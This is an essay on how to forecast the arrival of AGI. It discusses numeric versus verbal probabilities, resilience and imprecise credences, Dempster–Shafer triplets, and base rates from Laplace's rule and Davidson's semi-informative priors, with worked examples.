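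Progress in AI then slows sharply. Both forecasters had thought that such a slowdown had a 20% chance if scaling suffices and an 80% chance if it doesn't. A's credence that scaling suffices should therefore fall to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2,

and her credence in AGI by 2035 should fall to

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

B has also learned that scaling probably doesn't suffice, but his forecast never depended on that, so he stays at 50%. If there had been no slowdown, A would have gone up to 74%, and B would again have stayed where he was. (The calculation assumes that a slowdown bears on AGI only through what it reveals about scaling.)

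Before the slowdown, A and B would have accepted the same bets on AGI by 2035. Afterwards, their forecasts differed by 24 percentage points, although they saw the same evidence and neither made a mistake. Nobody who knew only their 50% forecasts could have predicted the difference.

A's inputs are also useful to other people. An engineer who has good reason to put the chance that scaling suffices at 70% can use her own figure in A's calculation and get 66%. If she had heard only "50% by 2035", she could not have combined it with what she knows.

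But A's reasons are useful partly because they contain numbers. If she had written only that AGI by 2035 is very likely if scaling suffices and unlikely otherwise, a reader would know that a slowdown should lower her forecast, but not whether to lower it to 45% or to 15%. So the example supports publishing reasons along with the final 50%, and putting numbers on the steps that lead to that figure.

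The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts in roughly A's form. One of its main inputs is the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In a 2026 update, the group's forecasters revised their estimates of how quickly the time horizon doubles, partly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had published a faster trend than before, and partly because new models had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024.

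Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon AI needs, at an 80% success rate, to fully automate coding. He cut his median from three years to one because Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Outsiders can check METR's trend, but this second change rests on one person's impression of one model. Stating the impression as a number lets a skeptic see which input to dispute, though it doesn't make the impression more reliable.

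### The same reasons at 20% and at 70%

A list of reasons can hide a disagreement just as a probability can. Suppose C and D both write that recent progress makes AGI by 2035 more likely, but that limits on money and electricity make it less likely, as do the failures of current AI systems on long, messy projects. Each would agree with what the other wrote, but C puts the chance at 20% and D at 70%.

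This can happen if both start from even odds but weigh the reasons differently. A reason's weight is the factor by which it multiplies the odds. In principle, that factor is the probability of the evidence if AGI will arrive by 2035, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it will not.

| | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting odds | 1 | 1 |
| Recent progress | × 1.5 | × 3.5 |
| Limits on money and electricity | × 1/2 | × 5/6 |
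| Failures on long, messy projects | × 1/3 | × 4/5 |
| Final odds | 1/4 | 7/3 |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 | 20% | 70% |

C and D agree about the direction of every reason and disagree about the size of every one. The table also helps them decide what to talk about. Their weights differ by a factor of more than two for recent progress and again for the failures, but by a factor of less than two for the limits, so settling how much electricity will be available would close less of the gap. (Multiplying the weights assumes that the reasons are independent of one another, given the answer. This is doubtful here, since progress and failures are partly two descriptions of the same systems.)

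Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) contains a real forecast of this kind. It concerns the time between AGI and an AI that, with its own laboratories and factories, could make a century's worth of technological progress in a year. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this gap will be less than two years, a 50% chance of less than ten and a 75% chance of less than fifty. He also gives a basic argument and considerations on each side. For example, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, points to a shorter gap. Someone could accept all of his considerations and still put the median at three years or at thirty, so readers can tell how he weighed them only from the numbers.

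A final number therefore adds less when the stated reasons are more complete. If C published her whole column of the table, readers could calculate her 20% from it, and stating the number would add nothing. Few forecasters publish anything so complete, and many could not, because part of what influences them is hard to put into words. In that case, the final number may be the only record of how they weighed their reasons. Whether anyone else should adopt the number depends instead on how good the forecaster's judgment is.

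### Words for uncertainty

C and D could have ended their essays with "unlikely" and "likely" instead of 20% and 70%, but people read such words very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate and later headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

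Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair" in assessing the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. According to an account cited in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), General Gray was still severely troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures, and he thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the key misunderstandings in the whole project.

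A shared glossary would remove much of this confusion, but it would do so by turning the words into coarse numbers. The official scale for American intelligence analysts, for example, now defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20% to 45%.

Numbers also make it easier to notice flaws in an argument. Yudkowsky concedes that they can expose a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. They can also reveal that an argument is unclear. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives a 60% chance that researchers will develop all the fundamental algorithms for AGI in time. A critic asked what the 60% was a probability of, which few readers would have thought to ask if the essay had said "probably" instead. That part of the essay seemed to be about whether AGI was feasible all things considered, but later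 parts allowed for the algorithms to exist and still be too slow. If the 60% and a later figure covered the same obstacle, the essay had counted it twice.

Someone can find an inconsistency in their judgments without knowing how to fix it. Yudkowsky admits that a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider does. Yet he doubts he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He can't say which attitude should change, and he declines to adjust one just to make them match.

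Some effective altruists defend explicit probabilities for putting "rational pressure" on a person's thinking. In *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, the blogger Violet Hour likes this defense, with a qualification. A poker player who knows the deck and the rules can gain by calculating the probability that her opponent holds a given hand, but a newcomer who has never heard of card games would do better to ask what the cards are and what counts as winning. Violet Hour suspects that people who forecast AGI are often closer to the newcomer, and is skeptical of most probabilities for its arrival, especially those given without a specific model.

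Ideally, people would understand AGI better before estimating when it will arrive, but those choosing what to study or where to invest have to decide now how much to rely on it arriving by a given date. Their probabilities will be poor, but a vague word like "likely" would be just as poor an estimate and harder to correct.

### Rounding the forecasts

People often worry that numerical forecasts are falsely precise. Someone who says "37%" may have no idea whether 30% or 45% would be just as good, in which case the added precision is meaningless. Friedman and colleagues tested for false precision in 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament.

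Friedman and colleagues rounded the numerical forecasts to the few values that common verbal expressions can distinguish, then compared their accuracy with that of the originals. If forecasters had been choosing more or less at random within the range of a word such as "unlikely", rounding would not have reduced accuracy. The researchers report that it consistently did, even when they used the expressions currently recommended to intelligence analysts. The detail lost in rounding must therefore have contained some information.

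Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters in particular. Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events.

The Brier score helps explain why rare events stand out. Under this score, misstating a probability by d adds d² to the expected penalty. Suppose the true chance is 40% and a forecaster rounds it to 32.5%, the middle of the official range for "unlikely". Her expected penalty rises from 0.240 to about 0.246, an increase of roughly 2%. If the true chance is 0.1% and she rounds it to 3%, the penalty rises from about 0.0010 to 0.0018, an increase of 84%. These percentages depend on the scoring rule, a dependence that a participant in the discussion of *Precision of sets of forecasts* also noted.

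Modest rounding loses little accuracy for the mid-range credences typical of AGI dates. A more serious limit on the study is that its questions, which came from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, typically closed within about a year. Friedman and colleagues conclude that explicit probabilities are justifiable "even in domains as complex as world politics", and their evidence supports that conclusion. But whether AGI will arrive by 2035 is a distant question as well as a complex one, and the study does not show whether forecasting skill carries over to such questions.

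Violet Hour describes what would justify assuming that a probability adds something to the reasons for it. Forecasters would have to be well calibrated on near-term questions, someone would have to understand which habits of thought make them so, and there would have to be reason to believe that distant events depend on similar processes to near ones. Forecasting tournaments give good evidence of the calibration and some evidence about the habits. It is much more doubtful that the arrival of AGI depends on similar processes to a change of government next spring.

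The study is good evidence that numerical probabilities for unique political events are not always spurious. For AGI, it gives some reason to prefer numbers to words, but no evidence that anybody can tell a 40% chance by 2035 from a 43% chance. The difference between C's 20% and D's 70% is large enough to matter even if neither can forecast to within ten points.

### Choosing now and changing one's mind

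C and D's disagreement matters when either has to make a choice. The investor from earlier has a safe project worth 40 to her and a risky one worth 100 if AGI arrives by 2035. The risky project is worth 20 with C's credence, so she should choose the safe one, but it is worth 70 with D's, so she should take the risk. She can't settle the choice from the reasons C and D share until someone weighs them.

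Yudkowsky's advice to plan for two years of warning or less may make that weighing unnecessary for cheap precautions, but not for expensive ones. A government that keeps an emergency team ready every year has to decide whether the protection is worth the cost, and the answer depends on how likely AGI is in the years when the team would otherwise not exist.

If the investor must choose today, it makes no difference whether she thinks like A or like B. Both value the risky project at 50 and would take it. But suppose she can wait until she knows whether progress has slowed. If she thinks like A, she expects a slowdown half the time, and after one she would value the risky project at only 26 and choose the safe one for 40. The other half of the time she would value the risky project at 74 and choose that. Waiting is therefore worth

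0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 74 = 57

to her, compared with 50 for choosing now, so she should be willing to pay up to 7 for the delay. If she thinks like B, she should pay nothing for it, because she would take the risky project either way.

Someone who has to make a bet or decision now needs only the probability and the value of each outcome. The reasons behind the probability determine how it should change as evidence comes in, and therefore whether the evidence is worth waiting for. A reader given only a forecaster's "50% by 2035" has to ask the forecaster for a new number whenever relevant evidence appears.

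Reasons also affect whether other people should share the belief. A good record can be enough, as with the weather forecaster, but Schwarz and colleagues doubt that the record on AI is good enough. They reported in 2024 that the average Brier score on Metaculus, where lower is better, was 0.182 for questions about AI and 0.11 for questions overall. Always answering "50%" would have scored 0.25. These scores suggest that the AI forecasts contained real information, but less than forecasts on other subjects, unless the AI questions were harder. They argue that a weaker record strengthens the case for making facts, reasons and models the main product of forecasting.

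They give an example of a published forecast that includes little of the reasoning behind it. In March 2024 the forecasting company Good Judgment released an analysis by 50 superforecasters of how the Covid-19 pandemic began. It listed base rates, scientific evidence, geopolitical context and the views of intelligence agencies as inputs, but gave no details of any of them. In the end, ten of the fifty disagreed with the main view. An outsider who leaned towards the dissenters' view would have found no reason in the report to change her mind or to become more confident.

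Schwarz and colleagues blame the incentives more than the forecasters. Tournaments need many questions to identify the best forecasters, so a contestant facing thirty to fifty of them does better to get each roughly right than to study one in depth. Schwarz once spent half a day on a single question about a Supreme Court ruling, one he had considered easy, and his models kept getting better. They prefer models to prose because a reader can substitute a fact or adjust a number and see the conclusion change. (They have a commercial interest here, since their company, FutureSearch, builds a forecasting system around reasons and models.)

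A reader of their post objected that bare numbers are useful for weather and elections, and for finding out what people believe. A sudden shift in a forecast can also alert people who haven't seen the reasons for it. The reply was that people usually prepare for every outcome of an election whatever the odds, and that a campaign deciding where to spend its next dollar needs a model of how voters behave. This slightly understates the value of the odds, because how much to prepare for each outcome depends on how likely it is. But anyone who hopes to influence when AGI arrives is in a similar position to the campaign. They need to know what the date depends on, which they can learn from A's inputs but not from her 50%.

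## Can the evidence be too weak for a single distribution?

Forecaster A reached 50% for AGI by 2035 partly by assuming a 50% chance that scaling is enough. She may have had no particular reason to assume 50% instead of 40% or 60%. Her forecast would have been 42% if she had assumed 40%, and 58% if she had assumed 60%. She could publish 50%, publish 50% with a warning that it may change, or say only that her credence lies between 42% and 58%. Some philosophers think the range is the only reasonable answer when the evidence is weak enough, while others think a perfectly rational person would never give a range.

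### Wide, fragile and imprecise

A forecaster who says she is "very uncertain" about AGI may mean that her distribution is wide, that her credences are fragile, or that they are imprecise. People often confuse these three meanings.

A distribution can be wide, meaning that it covers many years, even when the evidence for it is excellent. A physicist watching a single atom with a half-life of 30 years gives a 50% chance that it will decay within 30 years, and her 80% interval runs from about 5 years to 100. Reading more would not change these figures.

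A credence is fragile, or has low resilience, if the person who holds it expects further evidence or thought to change it a lot. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis 2023, first published in 2020) gives the example of guessing whether it is before noon in a place one has never heard of. The guess might start at 50%, but a few seconds online would move it close to 0% or 100%.

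A credence is imprecise if a set of probabilities represents it better than one number does. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Many philosophers would refuse to choose between 18%, 54% and 91%, and would say that the evidence supports something like the whole range from 10% to 80%. They don't just mean that people are bad at introspection. In their view, someone with the same evidence and unlimited computing power would have no better grounds for a single number. (Elga himself thinks they are wrong.)

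Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050, which is wide, but it doesn't show whether another month of research would move his median by six months or six years. A forecaster can also be imprecise without having a wide distribution. She might have one model that puts AGI between 2029 and 2032, another that puts it between 2045 and 2050, and no view about which to trust.

### The weight of evidence

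John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), distinguished the probability supported by a body of evidence from the weight of that evidence, which is roughly how much of it there is. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers and another holds them in an unknown proportion. Keynes gave a probability of 1/2 to drawing white from either urn, but he thought the figure for the known urn had more weight behind it.

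If somebody draws a white ball and puts it back, the probability that the next ball is white stays at 50% for the known urn. For the unknown urn, a person who began by treating every proportion as equally likely should go from 50% to about 67%, so her initial 50% was precise but easily changed by new evidence.

Evidence with more weight usually makes a credence more resilient, but not always. If A learns that a laboratory will publish a decisive experiment on scaling next week, she has more evidence than before, but her credence is more likely to change.

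By 1937 Keynes was more skeptical about numbers. He claimed there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention. The arrival of AGI looks like a similar case. Still, a firm deciding whether to open a copper mine has to act on some view of the price.

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability can explain. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather draw from the first urn when offered a prize for drawing red, and they still prefer it when the same prize is for drawing black. If they are choosing by probability, they must think red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, which is impossible because the two chances have to add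 up to 100%.

Ellsberg reported that some sophisticated people kept to these choices even after someone explained the conflict to them. The choices alone don't show whether these people disliked bets with little evidence behind them, which would be a matter of taste rather than belief, or had an imprecise credence about the unknown urn and chose cautiously because of it.

### A precise number with a warning

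Lewis advises forecasters to keep the precise number and state its resilience separately. He gives the example of a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, with a note that another five hours' work would probably move the figure by six percentage points. He also suggests comparing the forecast with what a better forecaster would say, such as by adding that one is 95% sure the median superforecaster would say between 0% and 45%.

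Lewis, like Friedman and colleagues, thinks rounding loses information, and he adds that the error carries into later calculations. If an analyst rounds 12% to 10%, anything she calculates by multiplying by that figure will be a sixth too low. Researchers found no significant loss of accuracy when they rounded ordinary forecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points, but Lewis thinks there was a loss too small to detect. The measured loss was larger with coarser rounding and with better forecasters, which fits his explanation.

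If A follows this advice, she can say how far she expects her forecast to move but not in which direction. Her current credence must equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely each is. If she expected to end up higher on average, she should already have raised her forecast. In the earlier example, she had equal chances of moving to 26% or 74%, depending on whether progress slowed, and these average 50%. She could publish "50%, but news about scaling will probably move me by 24 points", while B would publish "50%, and that news won't move me".

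Forecasters can test claims like these long before AGI arrives. A forecaster who expects her median to move by about one year over the next twelve months can check after those twelve months whether it did. The median in the AI Futures Project's revised model moved by years, so anyone who had expected a shift of a few months would have learned that she had underestimated how much it could change.

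But resilience depends on what the forecaster imagines learning. An hour's thought, a year of news and a conversation with a superforecaster could shift her credence by different amounts, so she has to say which she means. A credence can also be resilient for bad reasons, such as stubbornness. And if A has no reason to choose 40% over 60% for scaling, she may also have no reason to expect a shift of 10 points rather than 15.

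A bare range such as "30–50%" is ambiguous. The forecaster might have a best guess of 37% and expect her estimate to stay within that range after further thought, or she might be refusing to have a best guess.

### Refusing to choose

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks it is sometimes indeterminate whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or exactly as likely (DiGiovanni 2025, *Should you go with your best guess?*). He brought this view to the 2025 debate over the timeline models behind *AI 2027*, where he mainly recommended that forecasters not state distributions significantly more precise than seems justified.

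DiGiovanni described a modeler who is choosing a median for some input and hesitates between 40 and 50. If she can't find a reason to favor either, or can't tell which side's reasons are stronger, he would have her keep both values and everything between them. He doesn't think this makes every number acceptable. If he had to choose between 2030 and 2060 as his median for AGI, he would trust his impression that AI is progressing too fast for 2060 to be reasonable.

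One critic replied that a range of numbers is not a probability, and that DiGiovanni was in effect refusing to state a median. DiGiovanni answered that his beliefs were still probabilistic, but imprecise. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that nobody could specify the inputs precisely, but thought a quantitative model was still the most transparent way to communicate the group's reasoning. DiGiovanni thought that people with imprecise beliefs would be more transparent if they published imprecise forecasts, which could still be quantitative. The modeler could give both of them much of what they want by running the model with 40 and again with 50, and publishing both results.

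DiGiovanni argues against averaging when some reasons favor 10%, others favor 40%, and the forecaster can't say how their weights compare. Reporting 25% would give the two sets of reasons equal weight without grounds for doing so, and would hide the fact that the forecaster couldn't weigh them.

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that the only remaining dispute is how imprecise beliefs should be. That conclusion seems premature. The answer may be silly because nobody could know her own degree of belief to eight digits, or because the last six digits don't matter to anyone, and Lewis could accept both explanations.

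Ranges face a similar objection, because their ends are also precise numbers. If no evidence favors 25% over 27%, it is hard to see what could favor a range of 10% to 40% over one of 9% to 43%. Defenders of ranges can say that the ends are vague, but then the range only roughly describes a belief, much as 25% did.

Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that widening a credence to cover everything from 0 to 1 can make learning impossible. Suppose someone's set for the unknown urn includes every possible opinion about its contents. After a hundred white balls in a row, the set still includes opinions that initially gave a nearly all-black urn such high probability that the draws have barely changed them, so the range is as wide as before. A forecaster who answers "anywhere from 0% to 100%" about AGI by 2035 has the same problem learning from AI progress.

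### Lohn's die

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it. The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn applies it to AI catastrophe, but it works for any yes-or-no claim.

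Suppose someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. How strongly does this evidence support a star on the next roll?

- **Belief** is the share of the evidence that supports a star. Only one face definitely has one, so it is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two faces are definitely blank, so it is 4/6.
- **Probability** is 1/3 if one assumes that the hidden faces have stars as often as the visible ones.

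Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

The last column of this table shows the probability if half of the ignorance counts for the event and half against it. Lohn's brief doesn't include that column.

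| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Ignorance split evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |

An expert who says "25%" could have either of the last two triplets, and a policymaker would surely want to know which. With [0.25, 0.75, 0], she thinks she knows everything relevant and that chance will decide the rest, whereas with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] she knows almost nothing.

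The triplets can also show where forecasters disagree. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of human extinction from it by 2100 at 25%, and a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could give the same weight to the evidence for extinction. The triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] produce those probabilities, and they differ only in the evidence against extinction and the amount of ignorance. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups held these triplets, because nobody asked them. Two forecasters could likewise agree on the evidence for AGI by 2035 and disagree only about the evidence against it.

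The table's last row also shows a weakness. Lohn's formula gets 25% from four thousandths of the evidence and leaves out the rest, but splitting the ignorance evenly gives almost 50%. So the two experts share a probability only if both treat ignorance as Lohn does, and someone who knows almost nothing has little reason to do so.

The choice of method matters even more when experts' beliefs are combined. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that an event will happen. If the remainder is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the remainder is certainty that the event won't happen, their combined belief is about 4% under Dempster's rule, which is common, and 3% under Yager's. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, with less practice than they have had at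 giving probabilities. He values the method mainly because it makes people describe their ignorance.

### From one event to many dates

Lohn considers only events that either happen or don't, but "AGI by 2035" is such an event, and so is "AGI by 2050". A forecaster could apply his method to each date in turn. Suppose she divides her evidence like this:

- 30% points to arrival between 2028 and 2035.
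- 30% points to arrival between 2040 and 2070.
- 10% points to arrival after 2070 or never.
- 30% is ignorance, compatible with any date from 2028 on or with never.

Her belief in AGI by a given year counts only the evidence that limits arrival to that period, while her plausibility counts all the evidence that allows arrival by then.

| Event | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
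| AGI by 2035 | 30% | 60% | 43% |
| AGI by 2050 | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| AGI by 2070 | 60% | 90% | 86% |

Belief and plausibility transfer well. Each gives a cumulative curve, and risk analysts already use pairs of such curves, called probability boxes. If the forecaster treats belief as the lower limit on her probability and plausibility as the upper limit, her median lies somewhere between 2028, when plausibility first passes 50%, and 2070, when belief does. That range may describe her evidence accurately, but it is too wide to help anyone plan.

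The formula for probability can give a forecaster two different answers for the same period, which makes her forecast incoherent. According to the table, the chance that AGI arrives between 2036 and 2050 should be 75% − 43%, or 32%. But if she applies the formula directly to that period, she gets 0/(0 + 0.4), or zero, because none of her evidence points specifically to those years and 40% of it rules them out.

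To get a single curve, she would need a rule for spreading each share of the evidence over the years it covers. The simplest rule is to spread it evenly, but that is as arbitrary as the principle of indifference.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no perfectly rational person has imprecise credences. Suppose a forecaster's credence in AGI by 2040 runs from 10% to 80%. Someone tells her he will offer her two bets, one right after the other, and that she will learn nothing about AGI in between. She cares only about money, and a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not AGI arrives.

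| | If AGI arrives by 2040 | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

If she had a precise credence p, she would expect to gain 15 − 25p dollars from bet A and 25p − 10 from bet B. Bet A is attractive when p is below 60% and bet B when p is above 40%, so anyone with a precise credence accepts at least one. But her credence is a range that runs from below 40% to above 60%. The natural view is that she may accept or refuse either bet, and so may refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee her $5.

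The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted this result. He thought she had no obligation to judge both bets by the same probability. Elga finds that implausible, but he concedes that he has no further argument and can only ask readers to picture her turning down the money.

Other defenders want a rule that stops her from refusing both bets. If she bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%, she would accept both. But then a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives would be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga thinks that if it is odd for such weak evidence to fix her credence at 45%, it is just as odd for it to fix her price at $45.

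Refusing bet A might instead narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, and she would then accept bet B. Elga objects that she has learned nothing about AGI by refusing the bet. Her refusal is like choosing to wear a raincoat, which doesn't make people more confident of rain.

She could also keep her range and plan at the start to accept bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga replies that when she is offered bet B, her possible gains and losses are the same as if she had never been offered bet A. Since she cares only about money, he can't see why refusing bet A earlier should oblige her to accept bet B. Some decision theorists disagree and think a rational person sometimes has to follow through on a plan.

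Planning seems a better answer than Elga allows, at least outside the ideal case. Before the first bet, the gambler can compare whole sequences of choices and see that refusing both bets leaves her $5 worse off than accepting both, at every probability in her range. She can rule out refusing both without settling on a single probability. Elga asks why she should stick to the plan. That is hard to answer for a perfectly rational gambler, but a government can bind itself to its plan by committing its budget in advance.

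The argument also gives forecasters little guidance. Elga explicitly doesn't claim that the evidence makes only one number rational. Even if he is right, A still has to choose a number between 42% and 58%, and the two bets don't help her choose.

### Deciding whether to prepare

Suppose a government can spend 20 now on preparations that would avert a loss of 100 if AGI arrives by 2035. If the probability of AGI by then is p, the expected loss without preparing is 100p, so preparing is worthwhile when p is above 20%. The government's advisers say that the probability is between 10% and 50% and refuse to be more precise. This range doesn't settle whether to prepare, because the expected loss could be anywhere from 10, which is less than the preparations cost, to 50, which is more.

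| Rule | How the government decides | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint | It acts as if the probability were 30%, so it compares an expected loss of 30 with a cost of 20 | Prepare |
| Worst case (Gilboa and Schmeidler) | It compares the largest expected loss, 50, with 20 | Prepare |
| Best case | It compares the smallest expected loss, 10, with 20 | Don't prepare |
| Permissive (Levi, in its simplest form) | It may choose any option that is best at some probability in the range | Either |
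| Inertia (Bewley) | It changes policy only if the change is better at every probability in the range | Carry on as before |

Oddly, the worst-case rule can lead the government to use different probabilities for the same event. Suppose it could also pay 20 for an investment that returns 100 if AGI arrives by 2035 and nothing otherwise. Like preparing, this is worthwhile on average if the probability of AGI by then is above 20%. But the worst case for the investment is a probability of 10%, at which it loses 10 on average, so the government declines, even though it prepares as if the probability were 50%. Someone more worried about losses than missed gains might accept this, but applying the rule to each of Elga's bets separately would mean refusing the certain $5.

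Often the choice of rule makes no difference. Preparation would be worthwhile at every probability in the range if it cost 5, and at none if it cost 60. The advisers' refusal to give a single probability matters only when the cost is between 10 and 50.

Under Lewis's approach, the advisers would give a best guess, say 30%, and its resilience. The government would then prepare, at a cost of 20. Suppose the 30% is fragile, and the advisers expect a study to move it to 10% or 50% with equal chances. The government would skip the preparations at 10%, with an expected loss of 10, and pay 20 for them at 50%. That averages 15, which is 5 less than preparing without the study, so the study is worth up to 5. It would be worth nothing if the 30% were resilient. If the advisers had said only "between 10% and 50%", the government couldn't calculate what to pay for the study.

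## What can base rates justify?

Advisers who put the probability of AGI by 2035 somewhere between 10% and 50% need evidence to narrow that range. Researchers have been trying to build AGI for decades and, by most definitions, have not succeeded. Advisers can use this fact without any theory of intelligence, but to turn it into a probability they need a base rate, which is how often something happens in a reference class of similar past cases.

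### Seventy years of failure

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. His method works for failures too. Suppose each year of AI research is a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and a forecaster begins by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures she weights each value of p by that amount. Her chance of success next year is the weighted average of p:

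∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession.

AI research is commonly said to have begun at Dartmouth College in 1956. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, that makes 70 failures, and the chance for 2027 is 1/72. If 2027 fails as well, the chance for 2028 is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

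71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/81, or about 12%.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why this figure is too high. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year, so in 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. That is implausibly high given how long ambitious research usually takes. The 91% also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials.

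Davidson lets the forecaster start from a first-year chance of 1/N instead. In his standard version, she reasons as Laplace's forecaster would if she had already seen N − 2 failures before 1956. After n real failures, her chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). The fractions cancel as before, and her chance of success within the next m years is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%.

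She also has to decide when the trials began. She might count from 2012, when deep learning, the method behind today's systems, began winning image-recognition contests. That would give only 14 failures by the end of 2026.

| First-year chance | AGI by the end of 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by the end of 2036, counting from 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
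| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

All ten figures come from the same record of failure, but they range from 0.9% to 40% because the record doesn't settle the choice of N or the start date. The start date matters a lot when N is small and hardly at all when N is large, because the formula uses only the sum of N and n. Seventy failures raise that sum from 2 to 72 in the first row but only from 1,000 to 1,070 in the last.

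The median dates are even further apart. The formula reaches 50% when m = N + n − 1, which gives 2041 for N = 2 counting from 2012, and 2395 for N = 300 counting from 1956.

Davidson's model gives little support to the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. A forecaster with N = 1,000 gets a very low probability because she thought from the start that AGI would probably take about a thousand years, and the 70 failures have barely changed her mind.

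### Where N comes from

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that AGI hasn't arrived. To choose N, this person could look at how long other difficult projects took. Davidson uses four reference classes, and the last column of the table shows the result of applying his formula to each, counting from 1956.

| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by the end of 2036 |
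| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% or 7.8% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Below 5.6%, or below 2.6% |

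For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successful research efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. This list leaves out projects that never worked, so his conservative estimate is only a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research. That corresponds to N = 300, since 100/(300 + 99) is about 25%.

The second class covers general-purpose technologies with very broad effects. Davidson assumes that history contains two developments as transformative as AGI would be, and spreads their probability over time in proportion to technological progress. This class gives only an upper limit, because AGI must be less likely in any year than *some* transformative technology. The limit is loose because it rests on two cases, and perhaps neither is comparable to AGI.

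The data on conjectures are the best of the four. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that the share still unsolved halves roughly every 117 years, which gives each unsolved conjecture about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures if someone solved them, and that especially hard ones may be more famous.

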